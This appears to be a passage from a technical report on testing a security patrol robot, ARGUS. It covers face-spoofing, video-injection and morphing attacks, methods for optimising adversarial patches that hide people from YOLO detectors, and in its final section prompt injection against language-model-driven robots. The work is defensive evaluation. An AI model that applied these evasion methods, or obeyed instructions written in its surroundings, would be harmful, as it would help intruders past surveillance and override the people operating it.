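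Suppose an attack works with probability p at each attempt, and attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If 300 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the attack works less than 1 percent of the time.

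| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten repeats per scenario, as in the ARGUS tests, could therefore miss an attack that works one time in four. A single success in 300 attempts raises the upper limit on the attack's success rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, and the tester would need about 475 attempts in total, with no further successes, to bring it back below 1 percent.

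The attempts also have to differ from one another. Holding up the same photograph 300 times under the same lamp gives little information about other photographs or other light. If the tester instead uses photographs of 30 employees, ten times each, and results for one employee are as closely correlated as in the ARGUS face sample example, the 300 attempts count as only about 55 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 5.5 percent. Testing more employees with fewer attempts each would use the same time better.

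The limit applies only to the type of attack tested, so 300 failures with printed photographs are no evidence about masks or screens. Testing five types of attack therefore takes 1,500 attempts, or 25 hours at one minute each. The right limit also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so a door that locks after a few failures needs a less demanding test than one that allows unlimited attempts.

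Testers could start with the quickest checks. In a day or two, they can find out which ports, broker queues, web forms and operator apps respond without a login, and the database suggests that many robots would fail this check. Bluetooth and the cloud account come next. The long series of camera trials should also start early, because anyone can reach the camera. Training data and IDS rules can usually wait, since changing them takes inside access, but a harmless weekly test scan would show with little effort whether the IDS still raises alerts.

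Test results also go out of date. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, argues that a security certificate does not show whether a product is still secure in the week after someone signs it. Staff should repeat the login checks after every update, and repeat the camera trials whenever they change the model, the threshold or the camera.

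## Testing face recognition against photographs, masks, deepfakes and altered records

The door check is a sensible place to start the camera trials, because ARGUS lets people in on a face match alone. An impostor can get a match by holding a false face in front of the camera, feeding false video directly into the system, or altering the register so that it links the impostor's face to an authorised person.

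### How the attacks work

In a presentation attack, an impostor holds a picture of an employee, perhaps from the company's website, up to the camera as a print or on a tablet. A recorded video adds blinking and small movements, and deepfake software can make such a video from only a few photographs. Some deepfake software works live and transfers the impostor's expressions to the employee's face on the screen. A mask is harder to make, but it has the depth that a picture lacks.

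The published description of ARGUS includes no step that checks whether a face belongs to a live person. MediaPipe's landmark tool estimates depth from an ordinary image, so it returns three-dimensional points even for a photograph of a face. Those points therefore do not rule out a flat picture. A printed photograph of an employee might well open the door, and it is the obvious first test.

An injection attack feeds false images into the system, so it leaves nothing odd in front of the camera. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards body, covers attacks that replace the captured image before the software extracts facial features. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a draft international standard, distinguishes attacks that make the system accept a fake camera as real from attacks that swap the images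 on their way from the real camera. In ARGUS, an attacker could swap the images in the message broker while the impostor stands at the door.

Attackers can inject unmodified recordings instead of deepfakes, and the ISO/IEC draft lists images from an earlier session as an example. ARGUS keeps an image of everyone who enters, so anyone who can read its log has pictures of employees in the right place, often taken by the right camera. One reason attackers bypass the camera is that good detection software easily recognises a screen, as a speaker explains in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

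Someone with access to the web form can attack the register before anyone comes to the door, by enrolling a stranger or replacing the photograph in an employee's record. A subtler attack uses a morph, a blend of two people's faces that resembles both. An employee submits the morph as an ordinary portrait, and afterwards both the employee and an accomplice can pass. The robot is then working as designed, so no test at the camera will reveal the problem.

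### Measuring missed attacks and refused staff

Presentation attack detection, often called liveness detection, is software or hardware that judges whether the face in view is a live person. The usual measures come from ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the standard for testing it:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector passes as genuine. A plainer name is the miss rate.
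- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine people whom the detector takes for an attack, or the refusal rate.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks that get through the complete system, which means that they pass the detector and also match the victim.

Changing the setting to lower the miss rate raises the refusal rate, as with the matcher's two error rates, so a miss rate means little without the refusal rate at the same setting.

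To get through the door, a false face has to pass the detector and then match an employee:

chance of success = miss rate × match rate

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a NIST test, gives realistic figures for a difficult type of attack. When set to refuse 1 percent of genuine people, the best algorithm missed 13 percent of these attacks. When set to miss 1 percent of the attacks, the best algorithm (a different one) refused 20 percent of genuine people. Suppose that 90 percent of the false faces that pass the detector also match, that employees use the door 400 times a day, and that the matcher turns them away 4.1 percent of the time, one of the possible figures for ARGUS.

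| Setting | Attacks that succeed | Genuine staff refused by detector or matcher | Refusals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.13 × 0.90 = 11.7% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.959 = 5.1% | about 20 |
| Strict | 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9% | 1 − 0.80 × 0.959 = 23.3% | about 93 |

With the strict setting, guards would have to deal with more than 90 refused employees a day, and someone would probably prop the door open within a week. With the lenient setting, the risk is higher than the success rate for a single attempt suggests, because ARGUS allows at least two attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attack with an 11.7 percent chance of success on each try would succeed within two tries about 22 percent of the time.

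The 2023 edition of the standard also has a combined measure, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR). Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* describes it as a combination of the success rate of attacks and the false reject rate. Adding the two gives 16.8 percent for the lenient setting and 24.2 percent for the strict one, so the lenient setting looks better. This sum weighs both errors equally, which may be right for a canteen, but a hospital's drug store should give more weight to admitting an intruder than to delaying a nurse.

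Multiplying the detector's miss rate by the matcher's match rate gives the attack success rate only if the match rate is measured on attacks that passed the detector. Suppose half the test photographs are sharp and half are blurred. The detector misses 20 percent of the sharp ones, all of which match, and 2 percent of the blurred ones, 40 percent of which match. Multiplying the averages (11 percent missed, 70 percent matching) gives 7.7 percent, but the real success rate is 10.4 percent, because sharp photographs are more likely both to pass the detector and to match. The tester should therefore run the whole system and record the detector's result, the matcher's score and whether the door opened.

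Tests should also report a separate miss rate for each type of attack. A detector that misses no photographs, no masks and 12 percent of some third type has an average miss rate of 4 percent, but an attacker who knows to use the third type would get past it 12 percent of the time. Buyers should be careful with claims of "Level 2" under this standard. According to VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, the standard has no levels, and the ones in sales material come from the test programme of a laboratory called iBeta.

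### Results from phones and fixed cameras

NIST's 2023 test is no longer recent, but it covers more software than the others. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on images of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine faces. NIST kept the images secret so that developers could not train on them. The algorithms received only the finished pictures, mostly stills. The table gives the best result any algorithm achieved for each kind of impersonation.

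| Attack | Attack images | Best miss rate, at 1% refusals | Best refusal rate, at 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

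NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from 207 images, so the true rate could still be about 1.4 percent, or higher if the same few masks appear many times. Each row also shows the best result among 82 algorithms, and different algorithms lead in different rows, whereas a buyer gets one product. Ngan and colleagues found notable detection ability in only a small share of the algorithms.

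Many algorithms in the test made fewer errors on video than on a single still image. However, the test had only 54 videos of photographs shown on a screen, too few to establish a miss rate below about 5 percent. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation, but running four detectors might take too long on a robot's small computer, such as a Raspberry Pi.

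The US Department of Homeland Security has run more realistic tests, in which volunteers prove their identity with a phone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* summarises an early round with 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Fifteen of the systems tested were passive, which means they judged an image without asking the user to do anything. Six active systems asked for an action, such as a blink or a head movement.

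The median active system accepted 85 percent of genuine users, and the worst accepted 41 percent. Errors were about twice as common among people over 45 (20 percent) as among younger adults (9 percent). The median passive system accepted every genuine user. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2 percent of the prints and screens, but one missed 88 percent. "Liveness detection" bought without test results could therefore provide almost no protection against these attacks.

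In the Department's follow-up, only one of 12 passive systems met the required miss rate for attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system, from the company Paravision, missed 1.7 percent of attacks, refused less than 0.5 percent of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system missed 3.3 percent, refused 4.8 percent and took 23 seconds, which at 400 passes a day adds up to more than two and a half hours of waiting. Another active system missed no attacks but refused about 6 percent of genuine users.

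Companies tend to announce their best figures. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company Aware reports that its passive system blocked every attack of one class. But the only passive entry that met the requirement for attacks overall was Paravision's.

Good results under supervision may also not hold without it. The passive systems in the early round analyzed well-lit images taken with staff help. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested what happens without those conditions. They photographed 634 volunteers with three phones and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive detectors, which the vendors had set to refuse 1 percent of genuine users. About half the volunteers attended staff-guided sessions in office light (600 to 650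 lux) and near darkness (0 to 20 lux). All the volunteers took a picture with an app that gave on-screen instructions.

The benchmark was a refusal rate below 3 percent on every phone. Seven of the nine detectors met it in office light, four with the automatic app, and one in near darkness. For a typical detector, the statistical model gives refusal rates of 1.4 percent in office light, 2.8 percent with the automatic app and 5.4 percent in near darkness. At the door with 400 passes a day, that is about 6 refusals a day in office light and 22 in near darkness.

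A buyer could not have predicted some of the failures from the averages. One detector refused nobody in office light or with the app, but in near darkness it refused 66 percent of people on an iPhone, 38 percent on a Google phone and 4 percent on a Samsung. The software and lighting were the same for all three phones, so the differences presumably came from their cameras and image processing. A robot's camera is different again, which is a good reason to distrust vendor figures measured with any other camera. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the detectors also missed more false faces in the dark.

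Scores on public test images are even less informative to a buyer. Howard and colleagues point out that developers can train a detector on these images, and it then does better on them than on pictures it has never seen. It may have learned the look of one printer or camera. The tester should therefore make new prints and videos and withhold some of them from the vendor.

### Testing for injected video

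None of these results applies to injection. NIST deliberately left it out, and the ISO/IEC standard for presentation attacks covers only what happens in front of the sensor. CEN's European specification, approved in October 2024, was meant to fill the gap, but it is provisional, with an initial life of three years. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that it is the only such specification in operation. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on it and is listed as a working draft. ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, a registered project on testing deepfake detection in biometric systems, is at an even earlier stage.

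Laboratories already test against the European specification. In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post in Biometric Update, the laboratory iBeta says it scores each attack on factors such as the time and expertise it takes. A product passes a level if it resists every attack up to a certain number of points. An attack's score can fall as better tools appear, so a pass from two years ago may not show how well a product resists attacks today. The post gives 2027 as the planned year for the international standard.

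A tester of ARGUS doesn't have to wait for the standard. On a test copy, the tester can use an unregistered program to send a harmless recording of a consenting employee to the processing module and check whether the door would open. If the module accepts the recording once, it will most likely accept it every time, so this trial needs few repeats. In a second trial, the tester can replay a genuine recording from the day before through the proper account to see whether the system checks the recording's age.

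The ISO/IEC draft recommends combining two kinds of defence. The first protects the images on their way to the matcher, by detecting fake cameras or by encrypting and signing everything sent from the camera. The second checks the images for traces of manipulation, such as an odd blur around the mouth and eyes, or requires the person to make randomly chosen movements, such as turning the head left and then right. A recording or prepared deepfake then fails unless the attacker happens to have one with the right movements. The draft suggests having more than a hundred possible sequences. With only left and right turns, that would take seven turns in a row (2⁷ = 128), which is too many to ask of someone at a door.

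A random request to the person also forces the attacker to generate the deepfake live, with no time to polish it, and live deepfakes usually have more visible defects. The draft also describes requests to the camera, such as a random change of focus that has to show up in the picture. An infrared lamp that flashes in a random eight-step on-off pattern would work the same way, and a recording would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching it.

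The draft mentions using a phone's motion sensor to check that the device is really moving. A patrol robot could take this idea further. It can detect its own turns from its wheels and inertial sensors, and the whole scene in the video should shift at the same moment. An old recording would not match the robot's movements. The check should run on a different computer from the one that handles the camera, since an attacker who controls the camera's computer could adjust the video or fake the result. The defence seems promising, but no published study has tested it on a guard robot.

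### Forged and morphed records

Testing the register means testing people and procedures as much as software. An attacker doesn't have to inject an image at this stage, because pictures are normally uploaded through a web form. The tester can submit a colleague's photograph under another name to see whether anyone compares the picture with the person. The tester can also try changing a record directly in the database, without using the form, and raising someone's role from visitor to staff. All these tests should use a test copy of the register with invented identities.

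A morph is harder to catch because it really does resemble the person who submits it. A little geometry shows why a stricter threshold is a poor defence. Systems that use embeddings commonly scale each face's list of numbers to length 1 and take the cosine of the angle between two lists as their similarity. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated people. Let a and b be the lists of two people with similarity s. An ideal morph would lie exactly halfway between them, at (a + b)/|a + b|, and its similarity to each of them would be

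(1 + s)/√(2 + 2s) = √((1 + s)/2)

For two unrelated people (s = 0) this is 0.71, so a matcher with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both. To reject them, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, which would probably turn away many employees who have grown a beard or stand in bad light. If the two people already look somewhat alike (s = 0.3), the figure rises to 0.81. A real morph blends pictures rather than lists of numbers, so it will usually fall short of the midpoint, but it can fall somewhat short and still pass a threshold of 0.5. ARGUS compares landmark positions, and a morph's landmarks would also lie between those of the two people. The published material doesn't show whether they would be close enough for a match.

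A site can stop outsiders from enrolling morphed photographs by no longer accepting submitted pictures. Instead, a member of staff checks the person's identity document and photographs them with the site's own camera, and a second person approves the record. Two dishonest employees could still enrol a stranger. The procedure takes a few minutes per person, which is manageable for a register of 200.

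Staff can also search the register for the same face under two names. With 200 people there are 19,900 pairs, so a matcher with one false match in 10,000 would wrongly flag about two, which somebody can check by eye. This search would miss a stranger who appears only once, so staff also need to compare the register with the payroll. Timofte and colleagues plan digital signatures for all user transactions and audit trails that lead back to individuals. These would show who enrolled the stranger, provided the log is on a different machine from the register.

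Security certificates are unlikely to cover tampering with the face register. ISO/IEC (2025), a standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, excludes requirements on databases and communication channels. A product could pass that evaluation even if anyone with the password to the web form could add a face. The operator has to test the register separately, and probably has to insist on this test when buying.

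### What changes on a patrolling robot

All the error rates in these evaluations come from phones or fixed cameras. Each picture in NIST's test showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, roughly in the centre. There seems to be no published test of presentation attack detection on a moving guard robot, so everything below about distance and motion is calculated for a hypothetical but ordinary camera.

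A camera captures much less evidence of a fake face at a distance. For example, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 70-degree view has a focal length of about 1,370 pixels. A face 15 centimetres wide covers about 410 pixels at half a metre, the distance of a selfie, but only 41 pixels at five metres. Fine signs of a fake, such as paper grain, the dots of a screen or the edge of a mask, disappear well before five metres, so a detector trained on selfies has to work with images unlike those in its training data.

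But distance also makes some attacks easier to detect, because the camera can see the edge of the print or tablet and the hands holding it. Ngan and colleagues found that errors rose for every algorithm when the picture was zoomed in enough to hide these. An attacker facing a phone can hide them by moving closer. From five metres, a tablet 25 centimetres wide still covers about 70 pixels, and the arm holding it is in full view. The robot loses this advantage if its software crops the picture to the face before passing it to the detector, so the detector should receive the whole scene. A second detector that looks only for phones, tablets and sheets of paper near a face would be easy to add.

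Movement blurs the face. If someone crosses the view two metres away at one metre per second, a face about 100 pixels wide moves about 14 pixels during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. To reduce the blur, the robot can collect dozens of frames and keep the sharpest, and staff could program it to stop before it checks anybody.

People on a patrol route have also not asked to be recognised. They look at their phones, wear scarves and walk away. A robot with a screen or a voice could ask someone at a door to turn their head, but asking everyone who passes in a corridor would be impractical. That rules out most active systems and makes the weaker results of the passive ones in the Department's follow-up more relevant.

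Some people try to avoid being recognised by the robot. NIST tested this separately from impersonation, as evasion, and algorithms were generally worse at detecting it. On one undisclosed attack, the lowest miss rate was 62 percent for evasion and 13 percent for impersonation. Evasion gains an intruder little at a site where every unknown face raises an alarm. It matters much more where the robot looks for a list of banned people, since it treats a banned person it doesn't recognise like any other visitor.

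Each added distance or lighting condition multiplies the number of trials. Testing five types of attack at three distances makes 15 combinations, and 300 attempts at each would take 75 hours at one minute per attempt. It is better to start with 30 attempts at each, which takes seven and a half hours, and then run 300 on the combinations that came closest to success. The tester can identify these from the similarity scores, even if the door never opened. The tester should also record every refusal of a genuine employee under the same conditions, because the miss rates will be impossible to interpret otherwise.

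### Choosing defences

No single measure covers all the routes. The table gives a judgement of what each one would do for a robot like ARGUS.

| Defence | Print or screen | Mask | Injected video | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensing | Strong at close range | Weak | None, if the matcher uses only the colour video | None |
| Infrared image | Good against most screens, uneven against prints | Uneven | None, if the matcher uses only the colour video | None |
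| Several frames and angles | Good | Weak | Good, if compared with the robot's own movement | None |
| Signed camera feed | None | None | Strong after the point of signing | None |
| Controlled enrolment | None | None | None at the door | Strong |
| Badge as well as face | Attacker also needs a badge | Same | Same | Good, if the badge system is separate |

Depth sensing is the most direct way to detect a flat picture, but the lidar on ARGUS scans a single plane, so it cannot measure the shape of a face. A stereo camera measures depth by comparing the views from two lenses, with an error that grows with the square of the distance. With lenses 5 centimetres apart, a focal length of 600 pixels and matching accurate to a quarter of a pixel, the error in metres is z² × 0.25/(600 × 0.05), where z is the distance in metres. The error is 0.8 centimetres at one metre and 13 centimetres at four. A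 face is about 10 centimetres deep from the nose to the ears, so at four metres the camera can barely distinguish a face from a tablet, though averaging over many points would help somewhat.

ARGUS already carries an infrared camera, so an infrared check is the cheapest to add. Most phone and tablet screens give off little near-infrared light, so a face on a screen usually does not show up in the infrared image. How a printed photograph looks in infrared depends on the ink and paper, and a good mask may reflect infrared much as skin does. Ngan and colleagues did not test such hardware, so the operator has to measure the error rates in its own trials.

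Several frames from different angles can partly replace a depth sensor. If the robot moves half a metre sideways while looking at someone two metres away, the tip of the nose shifts about 16 pixels relative to the ears. The features in a flat photograph move like points on a single plane, however the attacker tilts it. The person would have to stay in view for a second or two. Timofte and colleagues mention "multi-angle facial recognition" but do not describe a check of this kind.

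If the camera signed its images, the matcher could reject anything a stranger puts into the message queue. The signature also needs to cover a time or serial number, or an old signed image would be accepted again. Experts quoted by Biometric Update on injection standards think signing in the camera's firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon. Until such cameras are common, the Raspberry Pi can sign images as soon as it receives them, though this leaves the Pi and the cable from the camera exposed.

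Requiring a badge is probably the best value of all. An attacker must steal the badge as well as pass the face check. The robot then compares the face with one record instead of 200, which cuts the share of strangers let in by the matcher in the earlier example from 18 percent to 0.1 percent. A badge also protects against people who look like an employee, whom no liveness check will stop because their faces are real. They would have to resemble the person whose badge they stole, not just any employee. In the median system in the Department's follow-up, false matches were about 11 times as common between people of similar demographics, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

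A patrolling robot needs special equipment to read badges from several metres away, and some people will have theirs in a pocket. Face recognition can still be useful there if it only sorts alerts. A recognised face in a corridor at night could lower an alert's priority, while the control room keeps the picture and the guard still asks for the badge. A face match should not, on its own, cancel an alarm, open a gate or weaken the response to a knife. With these limits, an impostor who fools the system with a photograph gains a few minutes at most.

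## Testing the camera models against printed patterns and written instructions

The face check is only one of the models that use the camera's images. An intruder who cannot pass for an employee may instead try to keep the robot from detecting anyone, using an adversarial patch. This is a printed pattern, optimised to mislead a model, that someone wears or places in the scene. Robots that use language models have another weakness, because they may follow instructions written on a poster or spoken in a corridor.

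### How a pattern hides a person

A YOLO detector, such as the YOLOv8 model in ARGUS, proposes many rectangles for each image and drops those that score below its threshold. To hide a person, a pattern has to bring the score of every rectangle around that person below the threshold.

Attackers find such a pattern much as engineers train a model, except that the model stays fixed and the pattern changes. A program pastes the current pattern onto photographs of people, runs the detector, calculates how changing each pixel of the pattern would affect the detector's scores, and adjusts the pixels slightly to lower the scores. It repeats this until the scores stop falling.

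Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, appear to have been the first to do this for people, whose looks vary far more than those of a stop sign. Their program minimises a sum of three terms:

L = α × L_nps + β × L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest "objectness" score in the image, which is the detector's estimate of how likely a rectangle is to contain any object. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so keeping it low produces smooth patterns rather than fine speckle that a camera would blur. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can produce. The weights α and β, set by trial, determine how much hiding power the attacker gives up to get a pattern that survives printing.

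The program also rotates the pattern by up to 20 degrees at random, resizes it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds noise before each run of the detector. A pattern that works only from one angle scores badly on average, so the optimisation moves away from it.

In digital tests at a threshold of 0.4, the pattern reduced the share of people that YOLOv2 found from 100 percent to 26 percent. The starting figure is 100 percent because the team counted the detector's own findings on the untouched images as correct. A pattern of random noise left 87 percent, so about 13 points of the loss came from covering part of the body. A pattern designed to lower the score for the label "person" instead of objectness left 78 percent. Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square, but judged it only by eye. It seemed to work well if the person held it in the right place.

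### Simulated attacks on newer detectors

Later studies mostly report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many of the people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, across all thresholds. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) group the pattern's pixels into larger areas of one colour, which survive resizing better. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) attack the rectangles' positions and scores, and the step that removes duplicate rectangles. Both teams pasted their patterns into the same collection of pedestrian photographs and again counted the detector's output on the unaltered photographs as 100.

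| Detector under attack | Detector used to make the pattern | Average precision left | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Same | 16 | Bagley and colleagues |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | YOLOv2 | 34 | Bagley and colleagues |
| YOLOv5, largest version | YOLOv2 | 78 | Bagley and colleagues |
| DETR, a transformer | YOLOv2 | 51 | Bagley and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 | Same | 7 | Yan and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 | Seven other detectors | 12 to 21 | Yan and colleagues |
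| Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design | Same | 28 | Yan and colleagues |

The YOLOv8 rows matter most for ARGUS. Even a pattern made for a different detector cut the score by about four fifths. This figure follows Yan and colleagues' text because the labels on their results table swap the attacked detector with the one used to make the pattern, and the values fit the text better.

The table is not a reliable basis for ranking the two methods, because the two teams' results differ even for the same method. Both also ran the 2019 method against YOLOv2 on these photographs, and Bagley and colleagues got an average precision of 25 while Yan and colleagues got 6. Details such as the size of the pattern on the body probably explain the gap. A vendor's single figure for resistance to patches therefore means little without a description of the test set-up.

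An attacker may not need a copy of the model. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's scores and hides 77.5 percent of targets, using patches with a median area of 8.3 percent. The attack makes a new patch for each image, which an intruder walking past a camera cannot do. But the result is a good reason to keep confidence scores out of anything a stranger can read, including the alert page and the message broker.

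Restricting the pattern to printable colours can make the attack much less effective. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a study of uncrewed boats, put a printable pattern on the hull and gave the attacker full access to the camera model. The pattern hid the boat from a small YOLO detector in 6 of 33 images and from a large one in 8 of 35. Against a transformer that the attacker had not seen, the rate was 5 to 8 percent. With so few images, the true rate behind the 6 of 33 result could be anywhere from about 9 to 34 percent. The pattern never made a detector mistake the hostile boat for a harmless one.

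### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

Physical trials are fewer, and their results are weaker. Bagley and colleagues showed patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, which let them swap patterns without moving anything else. They tested at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45 degrees either side. Their patterns usually beat the 2019 pattern, but the effect mostly faded with distance and varied unevenly from one distance to the next. With real people who turned and moved, the patterns failed in most poses. Patterns made for one detector did so badly in physical tests on others that the team judged the results "not good enough to be reported".

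Yan and colleagues are more optimistic about printed patterns. The detector missed volunteers who wore a pattern 24 centimetres square in offices and corridors. The team made 20 attempts at each combination of three distances and three angles, and reports high success rates, best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 86 percent. The larger problem is that the longest distance was 1.5 metres, while a patrol robot has to notice people across a yard.

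A printed pattern covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. With the camera from the face tests (1,920 pixels wide, with a 70-degree view), a 24-centimetre pattern is about 220 pixels wide at 1.5 metres and 37 at nine metres. Software usually shrinks the picture before running the detector. At a picture width of 640 pixels, the input size that Yan and colleagues used, the pattern is 73 pixels wide at the shorter distance and 12 at the longer one. As the pattern shrinks, neighbouring colours merge and the fine structure produced by the optimisation disappears.

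Printing shifts the pattern's colours, the cloth creases, and the camera's lens and exposure differ from those in the simulation. An arm may also cover part of the pattern. The random changes made during optimisation imitate some of these conditions, but the more conditions a pattern is optimised for, the less effective it is in any one of them.

Video makes hiding even harder, because ARGUS examines about 20 images of someone who is in view for five seconds. If the images were independent and a pattern hid the wearer in 90 percent of them, the chance of staying hidden in all 20 would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. But the images are not independent, and an intruder who stands still at a favourable angle may stay hidden for as long as the robot also stands still.

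A printed pattern that fails most of the time can still be a security problem. An intruder can choose the place and angle, rehearse by walking past in daylight, and lose nothing if the pattern fails, because wearing an odd shirt is not an offence. A person would notice a garish pattern on someone's chest, but control room staff look at the video mainly after an alarm, and a pattern that works prevents the alarm.

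The simulated figures overstate the risk that a printed pattern would stop ARGUS from finding people. Its YOLOv8 model looks for objects and vehicles, and the motion sensor and lidar that help it find people are unaffected by printed patterns. The weapon alarm depends much more on the detector. Researchers keep building new weapon detectors, such as the one in *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26* (2026), but apparently no one has published a patch trial against one. Using a patch to hide a vehicle or a bag left by a door is probably more worrying than using one to hide a knife, which can be carried under a coat.

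A tester should compare three conditions at each distance and angle: plain clothes, a random pattern of the same size, and the optimised pattern. Without the random pattern, the tester cannot tell whether a missed detection comes from the optimised design or from covering the chest. The tester should count complete walks past the robot that raise no alarm, rather than individual images. Screens and cardboard figures are a cheap way to find the worst angles, but the final trials need people walking.

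### Defences against patterns

The oldest defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add correctly labelled patched images to the training set. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2025) reports that a detector trained this way kept its accuracy on clean images and, in a flight simulator, reduced the success of adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In a review of earlier work, however, Bagley and colleagues call adversarial training somewhat effective but easy to get around.

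Another approach is to find the patch and either blank it out or raise an alarm. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) reports that a detector could spot older patches almost perfectly. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patch finders reached accuracies of 0.86 to 1.00 on the kinds of patches they had trained on, but an attacker will use a different kind. False alerts are also a concern. If a finder with an accuracy of 0.99 made errors equally often on ordinary images, it would raise about four false alerts a day when checking 400 people.

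*IAP* (2025) presents a nearly invisible patch that has beaten this kind of defence. The paper tests it against six patch defences, including SAC, which finds patches and masks them. The patch succeeded every time against SAC, while no other attack in the comparison succeeded more than 11.6 percent of the time. The tests used image classifiers, not detectors, and the attacker knew the classifier but did not tailor the patch to the defence. An attack aimed at the defence should do at least as well.

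Requiring agreement across images is easy, but it hurts the guard as well as helping. In the earlier example, 4.1 percent of harmless images set off the weapon alarm. Suppose that a pattern hides a knife in 90 percent of images.

| Rule | Harmless visitors who cause an alarm | Patched knives that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 image of 20 | 57% | 88% |
| At least 3 images of 20 | 5% | 32% |

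Both columns assume that the images are independent. The stricter rule gives far fewer false alarms but misses two in three patched knives. The robot could use both rules, saving the clip after one detection and calling a guard after three. Turning the robot for a second view would help more than either rule, because the patterns are so sensitive to angle.

If a robot has a second type of sensor, an attacker has to fool both at once. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, a boat that the camera misses still leaves a radar track, and a track without a matching camera detection is suspicious. The study assumes this check and does not test it. A second camera of a different type gives less protection. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing that evaded visible-light and infrared detectors together. The researchers designed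 it knowing that they had to evade both. It worked in a lift, a shopping mall and a street, and the detectors still found other people in the same scenes. Lidar measures shape, so a printed pattern cannot fool it, though an intruder can still hide behind something.

Certified methods come with a proof that certain attacks will fail. In a simplified version, the software divides the picture into 100 tiles and judges whether each tile shows part of a person, using only that tile's pixels. A patch that touches at most 9 tiles can change at most 9 of these judgments. If 25 tiles would normally be judged to show part of a person, at least 16 still will be, so if the alarm needs 12, no patch of that size can hide this person, whatever its pattern. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives guarantees of this general kind against patches that hide objects.

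The proof holds only under its assumptions. A person far away might cover 15 tiles, and 15 − 9 = 6 votes are too few for an alarm. A patterned coat could touch every tile. An attacker who knows about the proof would wear such a coat, and the guarantee would not apply. For a guard robot, the lidar that ARGUS already has is probably more useful than any change to the detector.

### Robots that follow what they read

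YOLOv8 can mislabel a poster but cannot follow instructions written on it. A vision-language model can, because it processes images and text together. It answers in words, which other software turns into movement. Some robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which produces the movements itself. Prompt injection occurs when either type of model wrongly treats text or speech in the robot's surroundings as an instruction.

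Whether a particular guard robot has this weakness therefore depends on its components, and there is little public evidence that many do. The ARGUS design includes no language model. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* lists Spot, Figure's humanoids and the four-legged Unitree Go2 as robots that people have connected to ChatGPT. Spot was used as a tour guide. The patrol robots that data centres buy may run quite different software, and in the deployments described earlier, people decide how to respond. A buyer should ask the maker whether any component interprets free text or speech from the surroundings, and what that component can make the robot do.

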